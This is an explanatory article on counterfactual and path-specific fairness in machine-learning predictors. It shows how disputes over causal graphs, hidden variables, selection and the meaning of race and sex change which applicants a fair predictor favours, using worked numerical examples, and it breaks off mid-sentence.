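# Fair prediction when the causal graph is disputed

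## Why does a fair predictor need a causal graph?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decision systems come to discriminate against groups of people and how to build systems that don't. Many of these systems are predictors, models that learn from past cases. A lender might use one to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, or a school might use one to estimate how well an applicant will do. If past decisions were discriminatory, the model can learn to repeat them.

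Some methods for preventing this start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. The graph shows which parts of a person's record depend on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that decisions should not unfairly depend on. The modeller then builds a predictor whose output those parts cannot affect.

The usual example comes from American law schools. The Law School Admission Council surveyed 163 of them and recorded the race, sex, entrance exam (LSAT) score, earlier grade-point average and first-year average grade of 21,790 students. A school wants to predict the first-year grade from the other data without bias by race or sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) used this problem in *Counterfactual Fairness* to introduce a definition of fairness that much later work builds on. The problem is difficult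 because, in their view, race and sex had already biased the exam score and both grade averages.

### What a gap in outcomes leaves open

Suppose one racial group gets lower first-year grades than another. Professors may mark the group down, its members may have gone to worse schools, or more of them may work night jobs. The correlation between race and grades is the same in each case, but any unfairness has a different source.

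The best-known real case is graduate admissions at Berkeley. In autumn 1973 the university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*). Within each department the rates were about equal, but women had applied more often to the most selective departments. The statisticians who did the original analysis also said that socialisation and education had "shunted" women towards crowded and badly funded fields, a point textbooks often leave out when they clear the university. On that view, the outcome was unfair even though the admissions offices behaved fairly.

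*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes two invented models of a university. In both, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments. In the first model, science departments admit 80% of applicants and arts departments 10%, whatever the applicant's gender. In the second, the university ignores department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women. Both models produce a gap of 14 percentage points, but direct discrimination accounts for all of it in the second and none of it in the first. The overall admission rates differ, but raising the second model's rates to 59% for men and 45% for women makes them match. No amount of data on gender and admission alone can then distinguish the two models.

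Records of department choice would distinguish these two models, but splitting the figures by department relies on a causal assumption. Loftus and colleagues note that this split only makes sense because department choice is causally related to admission, and some other splits would be misleading.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Leaving race and sex out of the inputs, an approach called fairness through unawareness, does not remove information about them, because other inputs carry it too. An address often predicts race well, and a person's vocabulary may reveal gender or upbringing.

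Deletion can even introduce unfairness that was not there before. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Write A for race, U for aggressiveness (which the insurer cannot observe), X for the taste for red cars and Y for accidents, and suppose that

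X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

An insurer that drops race and predicts accidents from X alone will charge more for red cars, and so will overcharge the group that happens to like them. If the insurer instead fits a linear regression on both X and A, the result is

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU,

where Ŷ is the prediction. The race term subtracts exactly the part of the taste for red cars that race accounts for, and only aggressiveness remains. So the fair predictor takes race as an input, and the race-blind one is unfair. Nobody could see this without first writing down what affects what.

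### Graphs, equations and noise

A causal graph becomes a structural causal model when each variable also gets an equation and a noise term. In one of the law school models the equation for grade-point average is

GPA = b + w₁ × race + w₂ × sex + ε,

where the noise term ε stands for everything else about the student that affects GPA. The graph by itself is less committal. As Plečko and Bareinboim explain, an arrow says only that one variable may directly affect another. The strong claims are in the missing arrows, each of which asserts that there is no direct effect at all.

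A descendant of the protected attribute A is any variable you can reach from A by following the arrows forward. A mediator is a descendant of A that also affects the outcome, like department choice at Berkeley. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) defines a proxy as a descendant of A that the modeller chooses to label as a proxy. A lender might label neighbourhood this way. The label records the modeller's judgement that influence through that variable is suspect, and the graph alone doesn't determine which variables get it.

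A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In a simple version of a model in Loftus and colleagues, Z affects both A and Y, so that A = Z + noise and Y = Z + noise, where Z and each noise term have variance 1. People with A = 2 then have an average Y of 1, and people with A = 0 have an average Y of 0, but intervening to change someone's A would not change their Y.

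A collider is the reverse, a common effect of two variables, and it makes data misleading when they include only cases with a particular value of it. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police stops. Suppose that race and some unrecorded factor both affect whom the police stop, but only the unrecorded factor affects who carries drugs. Race and drug possession are then unrelated in the whole population but related among people the police stopped. If officers stop one group on almost any pretext and the other only on strong suspicion, a larger share of the second group's stops will turn up drugs.

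### Changing one person's attribute

With a structural causal model, a modeller can work out what would have happened to a particular person had their protected attribute been different. The modeller infers the person's noise terms from what is known about them (abduction), changes the attribute (action), and recomputes everything downstream of it (prediction).

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, have a small example, inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority predicts fraud from income, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Nationality is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and

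income = 0.5 + 0.2 × nationality + noise.

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. His noise term is therefore 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. Now set his nationality to 0 and keep the noise, since that is what makes him Bob. His income as an immigrant would be 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. (The paper misprints his nationality noise term as 0 where the equations make it 1, but the income figures are right.)

Bob's counterfactual differs from an actual immigrant who earns 0.9. That immigrant has a noise term of 0.4, twice Bob's, so he has done better than Bob relative to his circumstances. Comparing him with Bob holds income fixed but changes the person.

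Counterfactual fairness is the requirement that a person's prediction would be the same had their protected attribute been different. Formally, write Ŷ(a′) for the prediction after setting A to a′ and recomputing. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for a person with attribute a and other features x,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′. The probabilities are there because the data may not pin down the person's noise terms exactly. In Bob's case, the fraud model has to treat a local on 0.9 and an immigrant on 0.7 alike.

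The definition applies to each person, so it is stricter than a rule about averages. Loftus and colleagues construct a predictor that approves half of each group. For half of the population, it approves people only if they belong to group 1, and for the other half, only if they belong to group 0. Every person would get the opposite decision if their group changed, even though the two groups' approval rates are equal.

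### Building a fair predictor

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A, which gives a way to build one. A change in A can affect only the variables that can be reached from A by following the arrows. All other variables keep their values in the recomputation, and so does anything calculated only from them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a predictor can use descendants if their dependence on A cancels out, as it did for the insurer.

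For the law school the recipe looks useless at first. If race and sex affect both LSAT and GPA, no observed input is left. But noise terms are non-descendants too, and there are ways to estimate them. Kusner and colleagues tried two:

- They posited a hidden variable, the student's "knowledge", that affects all three scores and is independent of race and sex. They inferred it from the data and predicted first-year grades from it.
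- They fitted LSAT and GPA separately on race and sex, kept the residuals (how far each student was above or below what race and sex would predict), and used those as the inputs.

A predictor that used every feature had a root-mean-square error of 0.873, and one that left out race and sex had an error of 0.894. The error was 0.918 for the residual method and 0.929 for the knowledge method, so making the predictor fair in this sense raised the error by about 5 or 6% compared with using every feature.

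They also simulated students with a different race or sex and checked whether the two ordinary predictors changed their output. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though the shift was smaller for the one that didn't use race and sex as inputs. Changing sex barely shifted either, because the fitted links from sex to the two scores were weak. The error figures come from held-out data and don't depend on which graph is true, but the fairness check does, because the simulation assumed that the "knowledge" model was true.

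### Direct effects, indirect effects and permitted paths

Counterfactual fairness treats all influence of A as objectionable. Many people would disagree, and would let a university reject more women if the only reason were the departments those women had freely chosen. Stating this view precisely requires splitting the effect of A into parts.

Let M be a mediator, and let Y(a, M(a′)) be the outcome when A takes the value a on the direct arrow to Y while M takes the value it would have had under a′. Then, on average over the population:

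- total effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)
- direct effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)
- indirect effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The last two add up to the first. In the first of Plečko and Bareinboim's invented universities, the direct effect of gender is zero and the indirect effect is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points. In the second, the direct effect is 14 points and the indirect effect is zero. These effects are averages, so they can hide differences between groups. Plečko and Bareinboim also describe a start-up that favours men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the direct effect is zero, even though the hiring rule uses gender directly.

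Neither effect includes correlation that comes from a confounder, and causal definitions generally permit that correlation, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out. This can seem too lenient, because the lemma would allow a lender to use the race of an applicant's mother, which affects the applicant's race and so is not a descendant of it. Kusner and colleagues reply that the mistake is then in the list of protected attributes, which should also include the mother's race.

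Path-specific fairness extends the idea from one mediator to any set of paths. The modeller marks some causal paths as permitted, meaning that their influence on the prediction is judged acceptable, and treats the rest as unfair. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair paths only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes the calculation, which goes through the variables in causal order, using the changed value along the unfair paths and the person's actual value everywhere else. If every path is unfair, this definition is the same as counterfactual fairness.

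Chiappa and Gillam work through a linear case. Suppose gender affects a test score, the choice of department and the outcome, while the score affects department and outcome, and department affects outcome. The modeller objects to the arrows from gender to the outcome and from gender to the score, but accepts the one from gender to department. The unfair effect is then

d + s(p + qr),

where d is the strength of the arrow from gender to outcome, s from gender to score, p from score to outcome, q from score to department, and r from department to outcome. The term sqr is easy to miss. It is there because part of the department choice follows from the score, and that part inherits the objection to the score. The fair prediction is the ordinary prediction minus this quantity, for people in the affected group. It still uses each applicant's own score and department, where an earlier method averaged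 over both and lost what they said about the individual.

Deciding which causal paths to permit is a value judgement. Loftus and colleagues make this point about the Berkeley admissions case, where calling the path through department fair assumes that applicants chose their departments freely. A causal graph at least lets readers see that judgement.

The graph also determines which features a fair predictor can use as they are. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, observe that the lemma reduces fair prediction to selecting the non-descendants of A, which is easy once the graph is known. If the law school's graph has an arrow from race to LSAT, the raw score is a descendant, and the school has to remove the part that race explains. If no chain of arrows leads from race to LSAT, the school can use the raw score. Experts disagree about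 arrows like this one, and different graphs can fit the same data equally well. In Bob's case, if the arrow from nationality to income is removed, his income would still be 0.9 if he were an immigrant. A fraud model that uses only income then passes the test automatically, however harshly it treats people who earn 0.7.

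## What do modellers disagree about?

Whether a fraud model was fair to Bob depended on one arrow, from nationality to income. Disputes over a single arrow are the simplest kind. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) write that people may also disagree about hidden variables and noise, and about which paths from the protected attribute should count as unfair. Later authors have added disputes about who is in the dataset and what a node labelled "race" or "sex" stands for. Some critics think race and sex don't belong in a causal graph at all.

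### Arrows

Russell and colleagues imagine a university that predicts which students will graduate on time, to help choose whom to admit to an honours programme. It knows each student's race, whether they have a job, and how many hours a week they study. In its graph, race affects whether a student needs a job, having a job reduces study time, and study time affects graduation. As evidence for the arrow from race to jobs, the university cites US figures in which 25% of Asian-American full-time students had jobs, compared with at least 35% in other groups. These figures show only a correlation, so a sceptic could accept them and still reject the arrow.

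Others might add arrows. Perhaps race affects study hours other than through jobs, or a job makes it harder to graduate even for people who study just as much. Neither arrow would alter the list of race's descendants, which already includes jobs, study and graduation. But an arrow from race to study would change the modeller's estimate of how many hours a given student would have studied had their race been different, and therefore the correction that a fair predictor has to make.

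People can also agree that two variables are connected but disagree about which one causes the other. The university thinks jobs reduce study. Someone else might think students who study less have more time for jobs. If race directly affects only jobs, reversing this arrow means study hours are no longer a descendant of race, and a fair predictor can use them as they are.

### Hidden variables and noise

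Kusner and colleagues built two fair predictors for the law school, one from a hidden variable called "knowledge" and one from residuals. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) note in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that the arrows among the observed variables are the same in both. The predictors differ in what they assume about the unobserved causes of the scores. If a student's LSAT score is far above what race and sex would predict but their GPA is exactly as predicted, the residual method gives the predictor the whole LSAT surplus as information about the student. The knowledge model explains both scores by one hidden quantity, so it attributes part of the surplus to chance.

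The form of an equation can matter too. Bob's income was 0.5 + 0.2 × nationality + noise, which means that being an immigrant costs everyone 0.2. Another modeller might think that it costs everyone the same proportion of their income:

income = (0.5 + 0.2 × nationality) × noise,

where the noise term now averages 1. If the noise in the original equation averages 0, both versions give locals an average income of 0.7 and immigrants 0.5. But Bob, on 0.9, now has a noise term of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and as an immigrant he would earn 0.5 × 1.29 = 0.64 instead of 0.70. The graph is the same in both cases, yet a fraud model that is fair to Bob under one equation can be unfair to him under the other.

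### Facts and values

Modellers can disagree about facts, such as whether race affects study hours, and about values, such as whether a fair prediction should allow for that effect. Russell and colleagues mention a strict meritocrat, who thinks the university should never replace a student's actual hours with counterfactual ones. A modeller can apply this view in the calculation by holding study hours fixed when race changes.

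Someone who thinks that race has no effect on study hours would do the same calculation, so you can't tell from the predictor whether its builder made a factual claim or a moral one. The difference matters because a good study showing that race does affect hours would refute the factual claim but not the meritocrat's moral one.

People often make claims about causes and responsibility together. Someone who defends Berkeley's admissions by saying that women chose their departments freely is partly describing what led to those choices and partly saying that applicants are responsible for them. Both kinds of claim also came up in the litigation over Harvard's admissions, where the opposing experts disagreed about whether to include the college's personal ratings of applicants in their models.

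Jessica, in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard...*, a 2023 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes an example from the philosopher Lily Hu in which the two are hard to pull apart. Jamal is a Black student with a 3.7 GPA at Pomona High School who has applied for a job. To check whether the employer treated him fairly, an auditor asks how the employer would have treated his white counterpart, Greg. But there are several possible Gregs:

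- Greg might have a 3.7 from the same school.
- He might have a 3.9 from the same school, if the auditor adds the average gap between Black and white students there.
- He might have a 3.82 from a mostly white school nearby, if the auditor thinks that race affects where people go to school and uses the national gap.

(A commenter on the post points out that neither school has the racial make-up Hu gives it, but the argument doesn't depend on that.)

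Somebody could look up the sizes of the two gaps. Whether race affects which school a student attends is a harder factual question. But choosing a Greg also requires a value judgement about which of these influences the employer ought to correct for.

### Who is in the data

Data on law school applicants leave out everyone who never applied. Fawkes and colleagues argue that this undermines most of the causal models in the fairness literature, whatever arrows they contain. Nearly all of these models assume that the protected attribute has no causes in common with other variables and that the noise terms are independent. Together, the two assumptions imply that

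X(a) is independent of A, for every value a,

where X(a) is what a person's features would be if their attribute were a. Statisticians call this ignorability. It holds in a randomised trial, because chance decides who gets the treatment. In the law school data it would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would as a group look just like the women who did apply. All of them would still have gone to college and taken the LSAT. That is doubtful now and would have been absurd in the 1950s, when most men at college would probably not have been there had they been women.

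Fawkes and colleagues accept ignorability for birth sex in the whole population, where sex is close to random, but it can fail after selection. If sex and grades both affect who applies, then applying is a collider, and looking only at applicants creates an association between sex and the noise terms. Police stops created an association between race and drug possession in the same way.

They can rule such models out for the Adult dataset, a popular extract from the 1994 US census that researchers use to practise predicting who earns more than $50,000. It contains everyone in the census data who met certain rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100. Women were only 0.475 times as likely as men to be in it. For ignorability to hold after this selection, every woman's chance of being in the dataset would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, times as high if she were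 a man. But a woman who met the rules was already certain to be in it, so her probability as a man would have to be about 2.1, which is impossible. So if birth sex is as good as random in the population, no model of the usual kind gives the right counterfactuals for this dataset.

A predictor that is counterfactually fair under such a model is still guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity, meaning that its predictions have the same distribution in each group, but this can be a poor substitute for counterfactual fairness. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who has it and still gets good enough grades to apply is probably exceptional, and would have had outstanding grades without it. The usual model treats this person as equivalent to an average applicant without the disability.

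Two modellers can agree about every arrow between sex, GPA and LSAT and still disagree about whether the graph needs another node to represent who applied.

### What the node stands for

Modellers who agree about all the facts can still disagree about whether an applicant's LSAT score is a descendant of sex, because "sex" can mean two things. If it means sex at birth, changing it could change a person's schooling, grades and LSAT score, so the score can be a descendant. If it means the applicant's sex at the moment of applying, the grades and the score already exist. Fawkes and colleagues argue that the right counterfactual would then change only the entry for sex, so the score would be a non-descendant.

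Race is harder to model because, in the United States, a child's race is correlated with the parents' education, wealth and neighbourhood. It is unclear whether a counterfactual change of race should change these too. Kusner and colleagues suggested protecting the mother's race as well, but this only moves the problem back a generation, because her race is correlated with her own family's circumstances. For this reason, Fawkes and colleagues don't think ignorability is a reasonable assumption for race in any population, and they leave race out of their analysis of selection.

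### Are sex and race causes at all?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the problem is worse than ambiguity, because the arrows leading out of "sex" misrepresent what sex is.

They criticise modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that someone could change without disturbing the others. Direct effects depend on this assumption. For example, the direct effect of sex on admission at Berkeley only makes sense if sex and department choice are separate things and "sex" still means the same when a modeller changes one and leaves the other alone.

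Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. They think a modeller shouldn't draw arrows in either direction between "Catholic" and Sunday Mass or belief in papal infallibility, because these practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. The relation is constitutive, like that between hydrogen and oxygen atoms and the water molecule they make up. Under modularity, if all Catholics stopped going to Mass on Sunday and went to temple on Saturday, "Catholic" would keep its current meaning and all its other effects.

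They say something similar about sex. People in our society associate mathematics with men and encourage men to go into it, and they think this is part of what being a man or a woman amounts to. On this view, a graph with an arrow between sex and department choice separates sex from one of its own parts.

Their argument about sex starts from what makes discrimination wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and unkind, but this isn't the same sort of wrong as rejecting women. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and saw them as suited to other things, rejecting them would start to look like sex discrimination. The earlobes are the same in both cases, so the special wrong must come from the social practices around them. But in a causal graph, those practices appear as effects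 of the attribute, and the modeller holds them fixed to isolate the direct effect.

If they are right, we can't learn much about whether Berkeley discriminates from how it would treat women in a world where men and women applied to the same departments. They would rather diagram what makes up a social category and then argue about which ways of acting on it are wrong. They don't say which prediction procedures would count as fair.

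Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar position by asking what race would have to be for a modeller to switch it. Switching might make sense if races were biological kinds, but they regard that view as scientifically outdated. If races don't exist, as sceptics hold, there is nothing to switch. If history and power relations created races, as constructivists hold, nobody can vary a person's race separately from them. Their practical advice is milder, which is that modellers should write down which account of race they adopt, whom they consulted about it, and what they hold fixed when they vary race.

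### Replies

One reply is that a modeller can reason about a change that nobody could carry out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report that Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, gave this answer to earlier critics of modularity. They respond that their objection is that removing one of the things that make up a category produces a different category, which may have different effects, not that the change is impractical.

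Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a person can belong to a category without having every feature associated with it. Someone can be a Catholic and reject the Pope, for example. This seems to leave room for counterfactuals about individuals, because a predictor deals with one applicant at a time, and changing one applicant's sex would not change what sex means in society. They answer that individuals matter here only as evidence about general categories. That may be true for a social scientist, but it is less convincing for an applicant who wants to know whether a decision was fair. So their objection is stronger against counterfactuals about whole populations than against those about one person. Even for one person, though, the modeller has to say what else changes along with sex or race, and that was the problem with the three Gregs.

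Another reply is to break race into parts. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, in a 2016 article that Fawkes and colleagues cite, describe race as a "bundle of sticks", with components such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. Researchers can vary some of these even though they can't vary race as a whole, and a graph can have a node for each, which makes the arrows better defined. But modellers who take this approach partly accept Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument, since they treat neighbourhood as part of race instead of an effect of it. Someone also still has to decide which components to protect and which to treat as ordinary mediators.

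Kusner and colleagues suggested studying perceived race, because experimenters can change how people perceive someone. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan put names suggesting different races on the same résumés and counted how often employers called back. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this proposal, arguing that there is no agreed perception of race and that a modeller would first need a theory of what race is. Their objection seems too strong, since the experiment shows how employers respond to names whatever race turns out to be.

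The bigger problem is that an employer's perception of Jamal can affect whether he gets a call, but not the grades he already has. So experiments like this one support an arrow from perceived race to a decision, but not the arrows from race to GPA and LSAT, which the law school's fair predictor has to correct for. To cover those arrows, the race node would have to include how teachers, examiners and everyone else had perceived a person since childhood, and no experimenter can vary that.

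People who accept Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument reject every graph that treats sex as a separate cause, and they don't propose another candidate graph. A predictor that is fair under all the candidate graphs would therefore not satisfy them.

### Many teams, one dataset

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018) is a well-known study of how far competent analysts diverge. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two people who didn't know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

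The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and numbers above 1 mean higher odds of a red card for darker-skinned players. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect, and none found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was, because 19 of the estimates were between 1.2 and 1.5 and the two highest had very wide confidence intervals (1.03 to 11.47 and 0.11 to 78.66).

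The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates (the other variables an analysis adjusts for). About 69% adjusted for the player's position and 38% for height, while three teams adjusted only for the number of games. These choices have causal meaning even if nobody draws a graph. Suppose coaches tend to put darker-skinned players in defence, and defenders get more red cards. Position is then a mediator, and the research question could be about the effect of skin tone with or without the coaches' decisions. Teams that adjust for position compare players in the same position, which leaves out the effect of those decisions, while the other teams include it.

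The analysts argued openly about whether to adjust for club and league. One team leader noticed that this adjustment might explain why some teams had found no significant effect. Other analysts doubted that it was legitimate, because the data recorded only each player's current club and league, while the red cards came from a whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their analyses without them, and then let each team choose which version to submit.

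The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work explained little of the variation. Not all of it came from causal disagreement, since the teams also used different statistical techniques. But the teams still didn't agree on what to adjust for, even though they were acting in good faith and had read and commented on each other's methods before submitting their final results.

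### Personal and political graphs

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Toward A Causal Framework for Modeling Perception*, describe this kind of disagreement formally by giving each person their own structural causal model. In their main example, two college admissions officers have to choose between two applicants with equivalent grades and SAT scores, and they look at the applicants' zip codes to break the tie. Both officers think that zip code affects grades and that grades affect the SAT. One of them thinks that zip code also affects the SAT directly:

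SAT = b × GPA + c × zip + noise.

The other officer leaves out the term c × zip. Both then ask how an applicant would have fared had they come from zip code z, a number that might stand for the wealth of the area. If the SAT affects the outcome with strength d, their answers differ by c × d × z, and they may choose different applicants. Alvarez and Ruggieri call this a structural disagreement. If both officers include the arrow but use different values for c, the disagreement is parametrical.

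Alvarez and Ruggieri measure how far apart two people are by comparing the probability distributions their models imply. Each model implies one distribution for the data as they are and another for every possible intervention. Alvarez and Ruggieri take the distance between the two people's distributions under each intervention and combine the distances, for example by averaging. The two people disagree if the result is above a chosen threshold. By this measure, people can agree completely about the observed data and still disagree, because they expect different things to happen if someone changes a variable.

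Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest that the arrows come from associations. The officer who connects zip code with the SAT associates the test with tutoring and expense, and zip codes with family income. The other officer has no particular associations with the SAT, so he draws no arrow. Race and sex are "loaded attributes", which bring many associations to mind and so tend to divide people. Alvarez and Ruggieri haven't tested any of this on real decision-makers, and they acknowledge that people may not reason as explicitly as the model assumes. They want to represent the disagreement without removing it, whereas Russell and colleagues went on to design an algorithm that makes one predictor approximately fair under several models.

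*A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2025) connects people's causal graphs with their politics. According to Lam, people on the left tend to explain gaps between groups by circumstances outside a person's control, and people on the right tend to explain them by individual choices. In Lam's graph of college admissions, race affects merit, merit affects grades and test scores, and these affect the decision. Someone on the right regards the data as unbiased and wants the decision to ignore race, so that it is independent of race among applicants of equal merit. Someone on the left regards the data as biased and adds an arrow from race to the decision to offset the bias, so that the decision is independent of race overall. The left may see the race-blind policy as covert discrimination, and the right may see the offsetting arrow as reverse discrimination.

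Lam offers no survey or experiment to show that people's politics predict the graphs they would draw, so the link is a hypothesis for now. Both sides' graphs include the arrow from race to merit. Lam marks their disagreement with colours, which show whether a person regards the influence along an arrow as bias. In the accompanying table, the indirect effect of race is zero on the right-wing view even though the path is still there, because the table records only influence that the person objects to. So on Lam's account, much of the political dispute is about which paths to permit. The underlying factual dispute is about whether the gaps come from unjust institutions or from personal choices, but a single arrow from race to merit covers both explanations. A graph would need separate nodes for things like school funding and hours of study to show where the two sides disagree about the facts.

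## How does the predictor change when one arrow changes?

Regressing accidents on both race and the taste for red cars gave the car insurer a fair predictor because race had no arrow to accidents. In a supplement to the same paper, Kusner and colleagues describe a similar problem for a university, with an added arrow from gender to students' later success that represents discrimination. If the new arrow has strength η, success is Y = γU + ηA, where U is now talent and A is gender, and the same regression reproduces γU + ηA. Changing a student's gender then changes the prediction by η, so the method is unfair for the university.

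The extra arrow changes the data by making gender and success correlated. The dispute is harder to settle when the data look the same with and without the arrow.

### One dataset, three graphs

Here is a constructed example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The protected attribute A is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A test score E follows a normal distribution with mean A and variance 1, so group 1 scores a point higher on average. The outcome, say a performance rating at work, is

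Y = E + 0.5A + noise.

The 0.5A is a direct effect, perhaps because managers rate group 1 more generously, and everyone agrees that it is unfair. They disagree about how A and the score are related:

- Graph 1 has an arrow from A to E, and no path from A to the outcome is permitted.
- Graph 2 has no arrow from A to E. A hidden common cause makes them correlate.
- Graph 3 has the same arrows as Graph 1, but the modeller permits the path from A through E to the outcome.

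All three graphs fit the same data. Graphs 1 and 3 differ only in a value judgement. For Graph 2, suppose a hidden variable H is 0 or 1 with equal probability, A always equals H, and E is H plus noise with variance 1. Scores then average 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, as before.

Graph 2 can describe realistic cases. For example, A could be the sex an applicant enters on a form and H the applicant's sex at birth, which affects both that entry and the schooling behind the score. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) has a similar case, in which an insurer predicts accidents from a driving record that correlates with religion. The paper treats the correlation as spurious and lets the insurer use the record, even though predictions will then differ between religions.

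### Deriving the predictors

Without any fairness requirement, the best prediction is E + 0.5A. Under Graph 1, the score is E = A + U, where U is the person's noise term. Substituting this into the equation for the outcome gives

Y = U + 1.5A + noise.

A fair predictor can use U but not A. Since A averages 0.5, the best it can do is U + 0.75, or

Ŷ = 0.75 + (E − A).

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*. They average the best unconstrained predictor's outputs for a person and for their counterfactual, weighting each output by the share of people in the corresponding group. No counterfactually fair predictor has a lower expected squared error if A is independent of the noise terms and a person's features and group determine their noise term exactly.

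Suppose Ana is in group 0 and scored 0.6. Her unconstrained prediction is 0.6. In group 1 she would have scored 1.6, and her prediction would have been 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1. The average of the two predictions is 1.35. Ben is in group 1 and scored 1.2, so his unconstrained prediction is 1.7. In group 0 he would have scored 0.2, and his prediction would have been 0.2, so his average is 0.95.

Under Graph 2, Ana would still have scored 0.6 in group 1, because A doesn't affect the score. Only the direct term changes, so her two predictions are 0.6 and 1.1, and they average 0.85. Ben's are 1.7 and 1.2, which average 1.45. In general,

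Ŷ = E + 0.25.

Under Graph 3, A affects the score, but the modeller accepts that influence and so holds the score at its actual value while changing A along the direct arrow. The calculation and the predictor are therefore the same as for Graph 2.

### Who gets in

If the arrow exists and the path is objectionable, Ana scores 1.35 and Ben scores 0.95. Otherwise, Ana scores 0.85 and Ben scores 1.45. An employer who hires everyone scoring above 1.0 hires Ana in the first case and Ben in the second.

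The two predictors rank two people from different groups differently whenever the person from group 1 scored higher by less than a point, which is true of about 26% of such pairs. With the cutoff at 1.0, about 19% of all applicants would get different decisions from the two predictors.

The dispute also doesn't have to be all or nothing. Suppose that A raises the score by c points and a hidden common cause accounts for the rest of the one-point gap. The same averaging gives

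Ŷ = E − cA + 0.5c + 0.25,

which is the Graph 1 predictor at c = 1 and the Graph 2 predictor at c = 0. Ana and Ben tie at c = 0.6. So two modellers could both accept the arrow, disagree only about whether it accounts for 50% or 70% of the gap, and still hire different people.

Fairness reduces accuracy more under Graph 1. Its predictor differs from the unconstrained one by 1.5A − 0.75, which is either 0.75 or −0.75 for everyone, so it adds 0.75² = 0.5625 to the mean squared error. The predictor E + 0.25 always differs from the unconstrained one by 0.25 in either direction, so it adds only 0.0625. A second theorem by Zhou and colleagues gives the Graph 1 figure directly, as the variance of A times the squared total effect of A, or 0.25 × 1.5². An employer who cares mainly about accuracy therefore has a reason to deny that the arrow exists, or to call the path acceptable.

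These errors are measured against the managers' ratings, though, and the ratings are biased. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, tested how much this can matter by adding a simulated protected attribute to the Adult census data and then corrupting some of the labels in one group. On the corrupted data, an ordinary predictor was right 82.8% of the time and a counterfactually fair one 77.0%. On the original labels, the fair predictor did better, at 82.0% compared with 80.3% for the ordinary one.

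You can't tell from E + 0.25 whether its builder denied the arrow or permitted the path, as with the strict meritocrat's predictor. But if good evidence for the arrow turned up, a builder who had denied it would have to either cut Ben's prediction from 1.45 to 0.95 or permit the path.

### Keep, drop or adjust

An institution can keep a disputed variable, drop it, or keep only the part that the protected attribute doesn't explain. For the test score, these options have the following results.

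| Treatment of the score | Predictor | Ana | Ben | Added squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep it and use A too (no fairness) | E + 0.5A | 0.60 | 1.70 | 0 |
| Keep it, leave A out of the regression | 0.2 + 1.1E | 0.86 | 1.52 | 0.05 |
| Keep it, fit with A, then average over A | E + 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.45 | 0.0625 |
| Adjust: keep only E − A | 0.75 + (E − A) | 1.35 | 0.95 | 0.5625 |
| Drop it | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5625 |

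Dropping the score is fair under all three graphs, but it leaves nothing to predict from. Everybody gets 0.75 and nobody is hired. A real employer would have other inputs, so the loss would usually be smaller.

There are two ways to keep the score, and they are easy to confuse. The obvious one is to regress Y on E and leave A out. The slope is then

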